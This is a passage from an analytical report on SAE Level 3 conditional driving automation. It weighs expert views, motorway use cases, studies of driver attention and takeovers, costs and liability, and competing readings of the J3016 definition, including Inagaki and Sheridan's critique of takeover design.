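The employees in these tests were not using a Level 3 system, although critics often cite the tests against Level 3. Business Insider's *Google's self-driving car project stopped working on a system* (2019) reports that the feature, called AutoPilot, required drivers to keep their eyes on the road. Most of the misbehaviour in the videos was looking away, which Level 3 permits. The tests are therefore good evidence that people do not supervise reliably, which is a stronger objection to Level 2 than to Level 3.

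Some of what Google saw also applies to Level 3. People came to trust the system within weeks, and one fell asleep, which Level 3 users are not allowed to do either. Krafcik said the videos also persuaded the company that using an alert to call drivers back was unsafe. That judgement applies directly to Level 3, but Google reached it by watching people misuse a system they were supposed to supervise. A modern car would also detect a sleeping driver, though not at once.

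### Why the researchers disagreed

The twelve researchers largely agreed about human weaknesses but came to different conclusions about Level 3. Marieke Martens of the University of Twente expected Level 3 or other motorway automation to be feasible within five years. She did not believe in Level 2, because drivers cannot keep their attention on the road and the automation for long periods. In her view, a Level 2 system works well only if it is reliable enough to be "Level 3 ready". Marjan Hagenzieker of Delft warned that driving skills deteriorate without practice, but thought that Level 3 and 4 cars on suitable roads, such as motorways, could make driving safer in the medium and long term.

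Neville Stanton of the University of Southampton was more doubtful, pointing to Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and the pilots misunderstood what was happening. He thought automated cars were worthwhile only if they freed people from all three of driving, supervising and liability. Until then he preferred "background" automation, such as emergency braking, which steps in when the driver makes a mistake.

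The disagreement depends on how much the car can do when the driver fails. Riender Happee, also of Delft, told Kyriakidis and colleagues that an automatic stop could prevent accidents in the hopefully rare cases when a driver is unfit to take over. But he said safety assessments must include human behaviour as long as people can be called on to drive. Merat considered the effect on road safety debatable as long as the design allows people to intervene at all, and that objection would still apply to a car with a good automatic stop.

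### A good Level 3 system is almost Level 4

Nick Reed, then at the UK's Transport Research Laboratory, drew a different conclusion from the same interviews. He thought it unrealistic to expect a driver to stay attentive and quickly grasp the situation after an alert. But he said that if a car could deal safely with a driver who failed to respond, then fully automated vehicles "cannot be far behind".

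Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina who studies automated driving, has made the engineering side of this argument. He told Reuters in February 2026 that a Level 3 car has to detect that it needs help, warn the driver and keep driving until the driver takes over. This takes at least six seconds, and probably much longer, while the car covers "football fields" of road. At 130 km/h, it travels 217 m in six seconds, or about two American football fields. If the car can reliably handle whatever happens on that stretch, and can also stop safely when the driver doesn't respond, it no longer needs the driver for safety and is a Level 4 car within its operational design domain. Smith would prefer regulators to allow Level 4 in a wide enough range of conditions to be useful.

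Inagaki and Sheridan (2018) make a more formal version of this argument in *A critique of the SAE conditional driving automation definition*. They derive the best possible design for a request to intervene and prove that a Level 3 system with that design should not simply be called "conditional driving automation". They conclude that J3016's definition is incomplete and that the scale lacks at least one level. Their proof supports the view that a very good Level 3 system no longer fits the Level 3 category, but it does not show that the remaining engineering is easy.

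Smith's argument depends on the word "every". A system might foresee 99 takeovers out of 100 and still be Level 3 if, in the remaining case, a sensor fails on a bridge with no shoulder and the car needs the driver. To reach Level 4, the manufacturer has to solve that case too, and the rare cases may cost more to solve than all the others together. In 2015, Maxime Flament of ERTICO, a European transport technology association, predicted that Level 3 might never reach the market. He assumed that no company would sell a system this distracting unless it could bring the car to a minimal risk condition without the driver. Level 3 cars did go on sale, but Regulation 157 requires them to attempt the kind of manoeuvre he thought necessary.

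Level 4 would not remove handovers either. A Level 4 feature for traffic jams would still reach its limit when traffic sped up, and its owner would normally take over to avoid being left on the shoulder. But a missed alert would delay the owner rather than put anyone in danger. Drivers would notice much benefit only if the feature covered most of a journey, which is why Smith attached that condition.

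For about a decade, carmakers have heard advice to skip Level 3. Driverless' *Waymo Was Right*, an undated trade article from around 2017, quotes a sensor company's chief executive who said that most carmakers were skipping it. According to the same article, Volvo planned to sell Level 4 cars by 2021, but it did not do so. In November 2026, Mercedes-Benz technology chief Jörg Burzer expected Level 4 production cars only after 2030, according to a report on a Chinese technology news site, 快科技's *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶* (2026). A driver who waits for Level 4 may therefore go without eyes-off driving for many years.

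Chinese executives were split on the same question in October 2026. He Xiaopeng, who runs the carmaker Xpeng, wanted to skip Level 3 and expected Level 4 technology in the second half of 2028, according to *5大企业高管同台激辩* (武, 2026), a report for the business outlet Yicai. Yang Dongsheng of BYD thought automation under limited conditions could arrive in 2028 and automation without such limits a year or two later. Yu Kai, who runs the chip company Horizon Robotics, was more cautious, saying that the leading supervised systems for city streets needed a critical human intervention about every 100 km, while Level 4 would need more than 100,000 km between them. City driving is harder than motorway driving, but a thousandfold gap is a serious obstacle to going straight from Level 2 to Level 4.

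Others defend Level 3. Gasgoo's *L3 is essential for mass commercialization of autonomous driving in passenger vehicles* (2026) reports that Zheng Yali of SAE-China, the country's society of automotive engineers, called it the necessary route to mass-market automated cars. An Audi spokesman quoted by Driverless thought the difference between Level 3 and Level 4 hardly mattered to drivers, because someone reading in a traffic jam would never have to take the wheel immediately. His defence also supports Reed's point that a comfortable Level 3 system has to do most of what a Level 4 system does.

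### Whether the benefit repays the cost

Krafcik, now on the board of the electric-car maker Rivian, has since added an economic objection. He told Reuters that carmakers and customers who have tried Level 3 are finding that "the juice isn't worth the squeeze". Paul Thomas, head of the supplier Bosch's North American business, doubted that Level 3 would ever make financial sense.

According to a McKinsey industry survey cited by Reuters, developing a Level 3 system for motorways costs up to $1.5 billion, roughly double the cost of a Level 2 system for city streets. The difference of about $750 million comes to $7,500 per car if spread over 100,000 cars, or $750 if spread over a million, not counting the extra sensors and backup parts in each car. The argument therefore depends on few people buying Level 3, which a high price would make more likely.

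Drivers face a similar calculation. Mercedes-Benz charged American customers $2,500 a year for its Level 3 system, according to 快科技, and €5,000 to €9,000 as an option in Germany. Someone who spent half an hour in suitable traffic on 220 working days a year would pay the American price for 110 hours of eyes-off driving, or about $23 an hour. At ten minutes a day, the price is about $68 an hour. Mercedes-Benz has stopped offering the system. Burzer has said that being first with a technology does not guarantee that it meets customers' needs, according to IT之家's *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶太超前，当下专心搞L2未来直接上L4* (2026). 快科技's *三大车企巨头集体撤退！L3自动驾驶要凉* (2026) reports that analysts at Mobility Global also named a narrow operating range, high cost and too little use as problems.

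Liability adds to the manufacturer's costs, because analysts expect courts to hold carmakers responsible more often once drivers are allowed to look away. A presentation by Smith describes a model law for US states under which a company is the legal driver until a person intentionally ends automated operation. The company would therefore still be the driver while its customer ignored an alert. He Xiaopeng complained that Level 3 merely transfers responsibility to the system, without improving safety or the user's experience. That may be true for a carmaker, but many drivers would consider freedom from blame a benefit in itself.

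Ford and GM expect the benefit to grow. Doug Field, a senior Ford executive, told Reuters that eyes-off driving could save drivers time immediately and affordably, and Ford plans to offer it on cheaper electric cars from 2028. Sam Abuelsamid, an analyst at the research firm Telemetry, told St. John and Householder that people will be more willing to pay once they can look away from the road, because they don't get time back until then. But supervised systems are strong competitors. Cao Xudong, who runs the Chinese driving-software company Momenta, said that the share of Tesla owners subscribing to Tesla's driving system had risen from about 20% to 55% as it improved, according to 武. That Level 2 system requires drivers to watch the road, but it works on far more roads than a traffic-jam feature.

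Krafcik's verdict is based on systems that work on few roads and mostly at low speeds. Abuelsamid expects a group of carmakers to launch eyes-off systems around 2028 that work at motorway speeds and on more kinds of road. The commuter with ten usable minutes a day might then have forty. At the same $2,500 a year, each hour would cost about $17.

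## The case that Level 3 helps drivers on highways

Most supporters of Level 3 defend it for highways, comparing it with the Level 2 systems people already use there. A Level 2 driver has to keep supervising a car that rarely needs help. Supporters argue that the car should take over this monitoring on roads where it can, so that the driver can do something else for part of the trip.

### Why motorways suit Level 3

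Motorways keep the two directions of traffic apart, so nearly everything a Level 3 system has to track is moving the same way at a similar speed. A car at 110 km/h takes 18 seconds to close a 100 m gap to a car ahead at 90 km/h. On a two-way country road, two cars driving towards each other at 80 km/h each close the same gap in just over two seconds.

Motorways also exclude pedestrians and cyclists. Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) write in *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments* that city streets are harder because they have pedestrians and cyclists, objects that hide them from view, changeable lane layouts and more complicated traffic rules. A pedestrian who steps out from behind a van leaves little time to brake. On a motorway, the system mostly has to stay in its lane, keep its distance, and cope with vehicles that brake, merge or cut in, so the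 manufacturer has fewer kinds of event to design for and test.

Many of the system's limits are also predictable. Maps show the next exit or toll plaza, and traffic services know about most long-running roadworks, so the car can issue a request to intervene early enough for the driver to finish a message before taking the wheel. Riender Happee told Kyriakidis and colleagues in 2015 that eyes-off driving might soon be possible and legal, particularly on motorways. Even Maxime Flament, who doubted that Level 3 would ever go on sale, expected automated cars to start on motorways and spread gradually to other main roads. General Motors now plans to follow the same order, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026).

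This reasoning assumes that surprises on motorways are rare and simple enough for the car to handle alone. Even if they are rare, they happen at high speed. St. John and Householder say engineers find it hard to prepare for events such as a deer running onto the road or a construction zone suddenly becoming active. The advantage of similar speeds disappears when a vehicle has stopped ahead, and a car at 120 km/h would reach one 100 m away in three seconds.

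*Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (National Transportation Safety Board [NTSB], 2026) describes two crashes in early 2024 in which Ford Mustang Mach-Es hit stationary vehicles at night on highways in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. Both drivers were using BlueCruise, Ford's hands-free Level 2 system. In each case, another car had swerved around the obstacle moments earlier, but neither the Ford nor its driver braked or steered. NTSB investigators thought the cars' collision-avoidance systems probably could not handle the situation. A Level 3 system would have to handle it while the driver was reading, so drivers can safely look away only in a car that detects much more than these Fords did.

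Higher speeds also leave less time for a handover. Thierry Bellet, a French researcher, told Kyriakidis and colleagues in the 2015 interviews what an American research programme had learned in the 1990s: drivers who have to take over in critical situations need larger safety margins and lower speeds to rebuild their picture of the traffic, and the road then carries fewer cars. Supporters can answer that a Level 3 car has to brake for sudden obstacles itself, although it can do so only if it detects them.

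Sceptics can also point out that motorways are already the safest roads in most rich countries, measured by deaths per kilometre driven. Automation has fewer crashes to prevent there, and it must beat a better human record to improve safety. Level 3 on motorways therefore probably won't save as many lives as automation might on other roads. This objection is weaker against the supporters' other argument, which is about drivers' time.

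### Time to do something else

Ford's Doug Field and the analyst Sam Abuelsamid talk of giving drivers time back. They assume that driving takes up people's time because it takes their attention, and that drivers relieved only of steering get none of that time back. Sterling Anderson, GM's chief product officer, told reporters that the company is building a motorway system that "actually gives you your time back", Claims Journal reports.

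A driver travelling 100 km on a motorway at 110 km/h takes about 55 minutes. With a hands-free Level 2 system, she can rest her arms but can't properly read. With a Level 3 system that works at that speed, she might read for most of the trip. This would answer much of the complaint that Level 3 in traffic jams frees time only in short, unpredictable pieces. But it depends on good weather, few roadworks and a system that doesn't need her to take over every few kilometres.

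The benefit also depends on drivers leaving the car alone, since they won't get much reading done if they keep looking up at traffic. Maureen August, who manages research at GM, told St. John and Householder that the company wants drivers to respond when the car alerts them, but not to take over when they feel comfortable and the car is handling the situation.

The value of the time depends partly on how people use it. At a conference panel on Level 3, published as *L3 Vehicles are becoming a Reality* (Yu, Nasir and colleagues, 2023), Mansoor Nasir of Ford noted that many of the activities people say they would choose, such as phoning and texting, are things many drivers already do. A sceptic could conclude that Level 3 adds little. Supporters can reply that people text at the wheel anyway, and that it would be better to do so in a car built for it. Nasir also expected people to take on harder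 and more absorbing activities as they got used to the system. Those activities would make the time more valuable but also make it harder to get the driver's attention back.

The carmakers making this case have a financial reason to believe it. Software services can earn margins of 30% to 40%, compared with about 10% for selling vehicles, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC in Claims Journal. Joel Johnson, a strategist who has worked with GM, told Reuters that carmakers' only reasons to deploy automated driving are to hold off Waymo or to charge more money. These motives don't make the benefit to drivers less real, but they do make a company's confidence in it weak evidence.

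Level 3 also competes with supervised systems that keep improving. In *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027*, DeMattia describes a Level 2 system that will steer, overtake and change lanes at up to 85 mph (137 km/h). If drivers mainly want relief from the physical work of driving, such a system may satisfy them. Supporters of Level 3 reply that people are bad at the supervision Level 2 requires.

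### Watching without acting

Karel Brookhuis, a psychologist at the University of Groningen, told Kyriakidis and colleagues that people "notoriously get bad marks" for detecting occasional mishaps. Bainbridge made a similar point about plant operators. Brookhuis considered this a major weakness of Level 2 in particular. In ordinary driving, constant small corrections help keep the driver's attention on the road, and Level 2 removes them.

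In *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent two Volvo S90s to 29 commuters around Boston for four weeks each. The cars had Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system that drivers are supposed to use with at least one hand on the wheel. Cameras filmed the drivers, and trained analysts recorded when they used a phone, handled the car's controls, ate, groomed themselves or took both hands off the wheel. The analysis covered only motorways and similar roads.

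Drivers were more likely to do these things with Pilot Assist on than when driving manually, at least in the second half of the trial. The likelihood rose between the first fortnight and the second in two of the three groups, and was high from the start in the third. Drivers were distracted more than 30% of the time while using the system, according to IoT World Today's *Study Finds Drivers Distracted by Automated Technology*.

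The trial has some weaknesses. Volvo updated the software twice during it, and the third group also received different training, which stressed the system's benefits. Reagan and colleagues therefore can't say exactly why that group behaved differently. Drivers also chose when to switch Pilot Assist on, and some may have done so because they already wanted to pick up the phone. Finally, the study measured distraction, which raises the risk of a crash, rather than crashes themselves.

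In a companion study, 14 people drove more than 19,300 km using Tesla's Autopilot, another Level 2 system, and triggered 3,858 attention warnings, according to Malay Mail (2024). That is about one warning every 5 km, or every three minutes at 100 km/h. The drivers usually responded within about three seconds by nudging the wheel, which showed the car that someone was there but not that they were watching the road. Many learned the timing of the reminders, and some used it to carry on with what they were doing between nudges, according to the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems*.

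Cameras that track the driver's eyes can also miss inattention. In the last five seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the road for only one second, in three glances of 0.4 seconds or less, and at the car's central screen the rest of the time. He had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds. NTSB investigators found that each brief look up reset the timer for the next warning, so the system counted him as attentive. The investigators also cite research in which cars with Level 2 systems crashed no less often than similar cars that had only crash-avoidance features such as automatic emergency braking.

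Two crashes aren't enough to establish how often supervision fails, and the Philadelphia driver was also under the influence and driving at 72 mph (117 km/h) in a 45 mph work zone. But what happened in San Antonio fits what the Volvo and Tesla drivers did and what people say about themselves. In *Habits attitudes and expectations of regular users of partial driving*, a survey of 604 regular users of three Level 2 systems, all three groups said they were more likely to do other things while the system was on.

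The obvious alternative to Level 3 is stricter monitoring. Nkusi and colleagues tested this in a Munich driving simulator, where 45 people each drove the same city commute five times. Their Level 2 system warned drivers who looked away for more than five seconds at a time, or for a total of ten seconds within any half minute. The second rule would have triggered a warning for the San Antonio driver. Near the end of the fifth drive, the system failed without warning. It did not respond to a 10 km/h sign and headed for a construction barrier, while the display still showed it as active. At 30 km/h, a driver had 5.8 seconds between the sign and the barrier.

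| | No earlier system limits | Five announced limits in each drive |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 22 | 23 |
| Intervened only after the sign, or not at all | 19 | 15 |
| Came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, or crashed | 8 | 4 |
| Crashed | 2 | 1 |

Twelve of the 45 drivers hit the barrier or came dangerously close to it, even though a camera monitored their eyes throughout. Drivers who had regularly received takeover requests trusted the system less and reacted sooner. The participants were mostly young men on simulated city streets, so these proportions may not hold on motorways. Still, five short drives were enough for some people to miss a hazard an attentive driver could have handled.

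However, in an experiment reported in AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers' Experiences and Behavior*, people had a higher workload with Level 2 automation than without it, which suggests they may have been paying more attention to the road. Six to eight weeks of practice with the car seemed to reduce the workload, though the effect varied with the type of road. New users may start out careful and relax later, much as two of the Volvo groups did.

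Sceptics of Level 3 can accept all of this and still object that a distracted Level 2 driver looks at the road some of the time and catches some of the car's mistakes, whereas a Level 3 user who is watching a film catches almost none. In the Munich simulator, drivers looked away for only about 20% of the time. Suppose, for illustration, that a Level 2 car misses one hazard in every 1,000 and its driver catches four-fifths of those, so that one in 5,000 gets past both. To be safer, a Level 3 car working alone has to miss fewer than one in 5,000, less than a fifth as many as the Level 2 car. The attention studies show that drivers monitor the car poorly, but whether Level 3 can do without their monitoring depends on how reliable the car is.

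Klaus Bengler of the Technical University of Munich, who later co-wrote the simulator study, took a position between the two. He told Kyriakidis and colleagues that nobody should expect drivers to monitor automation constantly, and suggested defining a period for which they could look away, as people already do briefly when driving manually. That would make Level 2 more realistic, but looking away for a few seconds at a time would not free drivers to do other things during their commute.

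### A step towards cars that need no driver

Some supporters value Level 3 mainly as a step toward higher levels of automation. Zheng Yali of SAE-China accepts that robotaxis, delivery vehicles and mining trucks can go straight to Level 4 because they work in closed or specific settings. But according to Gasgoo, Zheng thinks cars sold to the public cannot skip Level 3, for technical, legal and psychological reasons.

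The technical reason is that Level 3 cars in everyday use would meet rare situations, and engineers could use the data to improve and test Level 4 software. They might learn things that they can't learn from Level 2 cars, because a Level 2 driver often steps in before anyone finds out what the system would have done. However, the data would come from the roads where Level 3 works. Children rarely run out between parked cars on motorways, for example, so the data would help most with Level 4 on motorways.

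Zheng's legal argument is that setting rules on responsibility for Level 3 would give regulators experience before Level 4 arrives. Some of that experience should carry over, such as how to investigate a crash in which the car was driving. But some questions, such as how long a driver has to respond, arise only because Level 3 keeps a person on standby, so regulators may never need to answer them for Level 4.

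Level 3 would also let people get used to being driven by a machine. The Munich experiment gives this some support, since people's trust in the system before each drive rose over the first few sessions. But the group that trusted it more also reacted later when it failed. Getting used to Level 3 prepares people for Level 4 only if they also learn what the system can't do.

Companies disagree about whether Level 3 is a necessary step. Huawei, which supplies driving systems to Chinese carmakers, says it can't be skipped, while the software company DeepRoute sides with Xpeng, Gasgoo reports. Waymo has shown that a robotaxi company can skip Level 3, which Zheng's argument allows for. A carmaker that sold private Level 4 cars without first selling Level 3 would disprove the stronger claim that carmakers can't skip it. Even if Zheng is right, the argument gives a driver no reason to pay for Level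 3 now, because most of the benefit goes to the industry and later buyers.

### The conditions for making it work

The specialists on the 2023 panel thought Level 3 could succeed, but only if designers solved several problems involving the people in the car. Each specialist briefly described what needed study, and the panel did not report results from a joint experiment.

Nasir said Ford's recent user studies suggested that designers might need to rule out more activities than sleeping and leaving the seat. They could judge an activity by how much it delays a takeover, whether it occupies the hands or the mind, and how actively the driver takes part, then train software to recognise the forbidden ones. He also blamed the low speeds of the first Level 3 systems on a rush to be first to market, the sensors' limited range and a poor understanding of drivers. Because carmakers couldn't reliably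 tell whether a driver was ready to take over, they allowed only a few passive activities, such as watching a video on the car's screen. Drivers under those limits can't work on a laptop, so the argument that Level 3 gives people time back depends on better driver monitoring as well as better automated driving.

Chris Monk of the consultancy Exponent also said the car must monitor drivers to check that they are mentally and physically fit to drive before it hands back control. He thought designers could borrow from Level 2 systems, but those differ so much between models that it is hard to tell which approach works best.

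Shan Bao of the University of Michigan-Dearborn thought the benefit depended on drivers' trust matching what the car can do. Drivers who trust it too little won't use it properly, and those who trust it too much may miss its limits. Most researchers had measured trust with questionnaires, though some had begun to use eye movements and body language.

John Shutko of the research company Westat asked whether a car leaving Level 3 should drop to Level 2 or go straight to manual driving. Going down one level at a time keeps as much assistance as possible but risks confusing the driver about which level is active. Regulation 157 requires the cars it covers to go straight to manual driving, while manufacturers elsewhere can still choose.

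Brandon Pitts of Purdue University raised the needs of people over 65. A recent review had found that only 14 of the hundreds of published takeover studies measured older adults. In some, older adults performed worse than younger people, and in others they responded similarly. Pitts said one promise of automated cars was independent travel for people whose sight, hearing or movement makes driving hard. Level 3 can't provide that for people who are no longer able to drive, but it could make motorway trips less tiring for older people who still drive, if they can manage the handover at the end.

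## How readings of the definition change judgements of comfort and safety

Experts who agree about how well people pay attention and how reliably cars detect hazards can still disagree about Level 3, often because they have different duties in mind for the person in the driver's seat. In a supervising reading, that person watches the road and the system throughout and steps in when necessary. In an on-call reading, the person may look away but must take over when the car signals them to. In a safe-stop reading, the car can always stop safely by itself, so it is better if the person responds, but safety doesn't depend on it.

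J3016 supports the on-call reading, because it requires a Level 3 user to be receptive but not to monitor. The supervising reading fits Level 2 better. The safe-stop reading assumes more than J3016 requires, and a car that fully met it would be hard to distinguish from a Level 4 car.

### The readings in print

Even specialists use the supervising reading. *Levels of What?* (2021), by Novakazi, Johansson and other researchers at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology, says that the Level 3 driver "remains in supervisory control". Engineers sometimes use that phrase for any arrangement where a person oversees a machine and occasionally steps in, so it need not mean watching all the time. But the paper also says that a Level 4 driver has "no need to supervise the vehicle", which implies that a Level 3 driver does.

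American carmakers take the opposite view. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* says a person using a Level 3 feature has "no obligation to monitor the driving environment" or to supervise the feature. NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* likewise says the driver need only be available to take over on request. *Why Autonomous Vehicles Are Not Ready Yet* (2023), a review of the field, describes Level 3 as driving "without driver supervision" in limited conditions.

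*Driver-Net* (2025), which presents a camera system for judging whether a driver is ready to take over, comes close to the safe-stop reading. It describes a car that performs a minimal risk manoeuvre and stops in a safe location if the driver is not ready. Regulation 157 guarantees less, since a car that cannot change lanes may stop in its own lane. *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) says that at Levels 3 and 4 drivers "are allowed to intervene if needed", which treats the Level 3 driver's duty to intervene as optional.

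Some writers mix the readings. ADAS & Autonomous Vehicle International, a trade magazine, says that German law lets a Level 3 driver turn away and read emails, but that the driver "must continue to monitor the driving process". Nobody can properly read emails and monitor the driving at the same time. *When Context Dominates* (2026) calls the driver a supervisor at both Level 2 and Level 3, but then says a Level 3 driver only has to be prepared for a request.

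Novakazi and colleagues described Level 3 loosely in their introduction, but this did not affect their results because they tested Levels 2 and 4. In their Wizard-of-Oz study, a hidden human drove while participants experienced the car as automated. Twenty people each spent about 90 minutes on roads around San Francisco Bay in June 2019. The "Level 4" feature worked only in dense, slow traffic. When the congestion cleared, it gave the driver one minute to take over. If the driver did nothing, it could keep driving where conditions allowed or perform a minimal risk manoeuvre. Apart from the long warning, many people would take this for a Level 3 traffic-jam feature. The researchers had good reason to call it Level 4, because it never needed the driver, but someone who reads Level 3 as including a safe stop could cite the same experience as evidence about Level 3.

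In other studies, the choice of duty affects the experiment itself. *Exploring the Temporal Design of Olfactory-Auditory Takeover Reminders* tested peppermint scent added to an audible alert. Participants first spent 20 minutes in a simulator on a monotonous automated drive, watching the road with nothing else to do. The researchers deliberately left out other activities and acknowledge that this narrows their findings. The results are about bored supervisors and may not hold for someone absorbed in a film.

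How the definition is read can also change which drivers seem to be a problem. *A General Set-Based Framework for Cognitive State Estimation*, which assumes that Level 3 needs supervision, suggests that drivers who watch too closely and drivers who trust the car too much might both be safer without automation. It proposes a car that adapts to the driver, for instance by giving a longer warning to someone who trusts it too much. On the on-call reading, only the drivers who trust the car too much are a problem, because they may ignore a request to take over.

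### The same hour on a motorway

Suppose a woman travels on a motorway for an hour. Her car does the driving for 50 minutes and prompts her to take over twice, once for roadworks and once for her exit. She spends about two minutes per handover putting things away and settling down again, which leaves her 46 minutes for other activities.

| Her duty | Comfort | Time she can use | Main dangers |
|---|---|---|---|
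| Supervise throughout | She rests her hands and feet but has to stay vigilant | None | Her attention lapses just when the car misses a hazard |
| Look away if she likes, but respond | She can relax if she trusts the warning to come in time | About 46 minutes, awake | She misses a request or takes over badly, or the car misses a hazard |
| Respond if convenient, because the car can stop safely | She can relax, and a missed request only delays her | About 46 minutes, or more if she may sleep | The car misses a hazard, or another vehicle hits hers after it stops |

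Several of the experts who disagree about Level 3 are talking about different readings of the definition. Natasha Merat's doubts are about a driver who has to supervise the car. GM's Tyson Becker, when he talks of watching films, seems to have in mind a driver who only has to respond when called on. Nick Reed's argument about full automation starts from a car that can bring itself to a safe stop.

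Some invented numbers illustrate how much the risk can differ. Suppose that once in 100,000 hours the car misses a hazard and will crash unless the woman steps in. She catches four out of five of these hazards when supervising and none when looking away. She fails to answer one request in 100,000 when supervising and one in 10,000 when looking away. An unanswered request ends in a crash one time in ten if the car cannot stop safely, and one in 1,000 if it can.

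| Crashes per million hours | Hazards the car missed | Unanswered requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervising | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| On call | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Safe stop | 10 | 0.2 | 10.2 |

Supervising is safest here, although it gives her no free time. If better sensors cut missed hazards to a tenth, the totals fall to 2.2 for supervising, 21 for on call and 1.2 for the safe stop. The safe stop becomes the safest of the three, while the on-call driver gains much less because most of her crashes come from handovers. Two engineers who are equally optimistic about sensors could therefore reach opposite conclusions about Level 3. The example leaves out people who respond but steer badly, whom an automatic stop does not help.

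### What comfort includes

Comfort is harder to compare than free time, and *Motion Comfort Optimization for Autonomous Vehicles* notes that researchers have no standard definition of it. In *Conceptualising user comfort in automated driving*, Peng, Horn and colleagues (2024) tried to work out what the word covers. In July 2021 they held a two-hour online workshop with nine specialists, organised from the University of Leeds. The specialists wrote down words for feeling comfortable and uncomfortable, first in a taxi, bus or train and then in an automated car. All nine, including Merat, became co-authors, so the results are informed opinion.

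The researchers sorted the words for automated cars into seven aspects of comfort:

- feeling at ease
- feeling safe
- physical comfort
- pleasantness
- being able to do other things
- a design that meets the user's expectations
- good communication from the car

Discomfort had ten aspects. Six were roughly the opposites of items on the first list: unease, physical discomfort, feeling unsafe, being unable to do other things, disappointed expectations and poor communication. The others were lack of control, lack of privacy, distrust of AI and worry about what other people think. As an example of that last worry, one expert seldom used adaptive cruise control because it kept strictly to the speed limit while surrounding traffic went faster. A Level 3 car that obeys the limit could cause the same embarrassment.

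Removing discomfort does not by itself make a ride comfortable. Peng and colleagues found that people feel discomfort strongly but may hardly notice comfort, and they think measures such as heart rate will detect discomfort better than comfort. A finding of less stress with automation therefore covers only part of what these experts mean by comfort.

Control appears only on the discomfort list, as something people miss when they don't have it. Level 3 has an advantage here over a bus or some Level 4 cars, because the user can take over the driving at any moment. But a supervisor is responsible for a car that the system is in effect driving, and a user on call may feel least in control just after a request to take over, before she has understood the traffic. Some of the experts also pointed out that looking away from the road can cause motion sickness, so the activity that makes the journey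 useful could also make the user feel ill.

The workshop was about Level 4, where the user never has to take over for safety. Neither list has a category for having to stay ready to drive. The results fit the safe-stop reading well enough, but anyone who applies them to a person who must stay ready to drive may overestimate how comfortable that person is.

### How ready is ready?

In *A human factors perspective on how to keep SAE Level 3*, Gerber, Schroeter and Ho (2023) criticise SAE International for not defining the state a fallback-ready user must be in or how a user gets into it. They interviewed 15 experts from universities, research centres and vehicle manufacturers.

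The experts wanted the user to stay in the same physical and sensory condition as an ordinary driver, which would probably rule out a reclined seat or noise-cancelling headphones. The user's state of mind, including alertness and motivation, would remain the harder problem. The experts also wanted to limit other activities to those on the car's built-in entertainment system, and to have the car restrict or interrupt these activities when the situation required it.

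This limit is stricter than J3016's receptivity but looser than supervision. The woman on the motorway could watch a film on the car's screen but could not work on her laptop. GM plans to allow laptops and phones. Both positions fit the on-call reading, but the 46 minutes are worth much more to her under GM's. The experts' limit has a practical advantage, since a car can switch off its own screen but not her laptop.

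The definition is equally unclear about the length of the warning. In *SAE J3016 Fifty shades of gray from L2 to L3*, a discussion among analysts at S&P Global Mobility, MacRae and Khan (2023) call the Level 3 text "vague and abstract". They ask how much attention a driver must give the road, how to measure it, and how long the driver may safely take to respond. They also want a measurable definition of a successful handover. A driver who grabs the wheel within two seconds and swerves has resumed driving, but few people would call that a success. Mercedes-Benz said it would accept responsibility if its system failed but not if the driver failed in a duty of care, and MacRae and Khan ask what that duty involves.

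Regulation 157 settles some of these questions by requiring checks on the driver and at least ten seconds' warning, but only for the systems and countries it covers. Under J3016, a car that gave five seconds' warning and one that gave a minute would both be Level 3. As Kim and colleagues point out, two Level 3 systems can differ in their functions and safety measures. An expert used to German rules may therefore picture a safer car than an expert in a country with no such rules.

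### If nobody responds

The remaining gap is what the car does when a request goes unanswered. Inagaki and Sheridan's 2018 critique concentrates on it. They worked from the 2016 edition of J3016 and took it to mean that the system switches off some time after the request, whether or not anyone is driving. They compared that design with three alternatives:

- The system switches off only after confirming that the driver has taken over. Otherwise it keeps control and tries to reach a minimal risk condition.
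- The driver may refuse the request, and the system then tries to reach a minimal risk condition. If the driver gives no answer at all, it switches off.
- The system tells the driver to take over at once and switches off shortly afterwards.

Let *p* be the probability that the driver takes over, *a* the benefit of a successful takeover, *b* the benefit when the car handles the problem itself, and *c* the harm when nobody controls a moving car. A system that switches off whether or not the driver takes over has an expected benefit of *pa* − (1 − *p*)*c*. A system that keeps control until the driver takes over has an expected benefit of *pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*. The second is higher by (1 − *p*)(*b* + *c*), so the system that keeps control is better unless every driver takes over.

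The option to refuse comes second, because it protects drivers who know they can't cope but not those who are asleep. The immediate switch-off comes last, because fewer drivers take over in time and those who do may drive badly.

The proof is sound but not very surprising, because a car that keeps control when the driver doesn't respond is obviously better than one that gives it up. It also assumes that drivers are equally likely to take over whether or not the car can stop by itself. Drivers who know it can might ignore more requests. That would shrink the advantage, but could not reverse it if an uncontrolled car does enough harm.

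Slowing the car during a takeover request gives the driver more time and makes panic less likely, which helps when the car would otherwise have nobody in control. If the car can handle the problem itself, however, encouraging the driver to take over helps only when the driver would do better than the car (*a* > *b*).

Inagaki and Sheridan propose two ways to fix the scale. SAE International could restore the category called High Automation from its 2014 edition and place it between Levels 3 and 4. A car in this category would warn the driver several seconds ahead and reach a minimal risk condition itself if the driver failed to act. Alternatively, SAE International could change the definition of Level 3 to let the automation provide the fallback when the driver does not. They also suggest a more gradual handover, in which the driver and system share control for a while through forces on the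 steering wheel.

The 2021 edition of J3016 lets a Level 3 car stop by itself but still doesn't require it to. Regulation 157 requires the car to try, so cars approved under it already follow roughly the design that Inagaki and Sheridan considered best. Their criticism now applies more strongly to the definition than to those cars.

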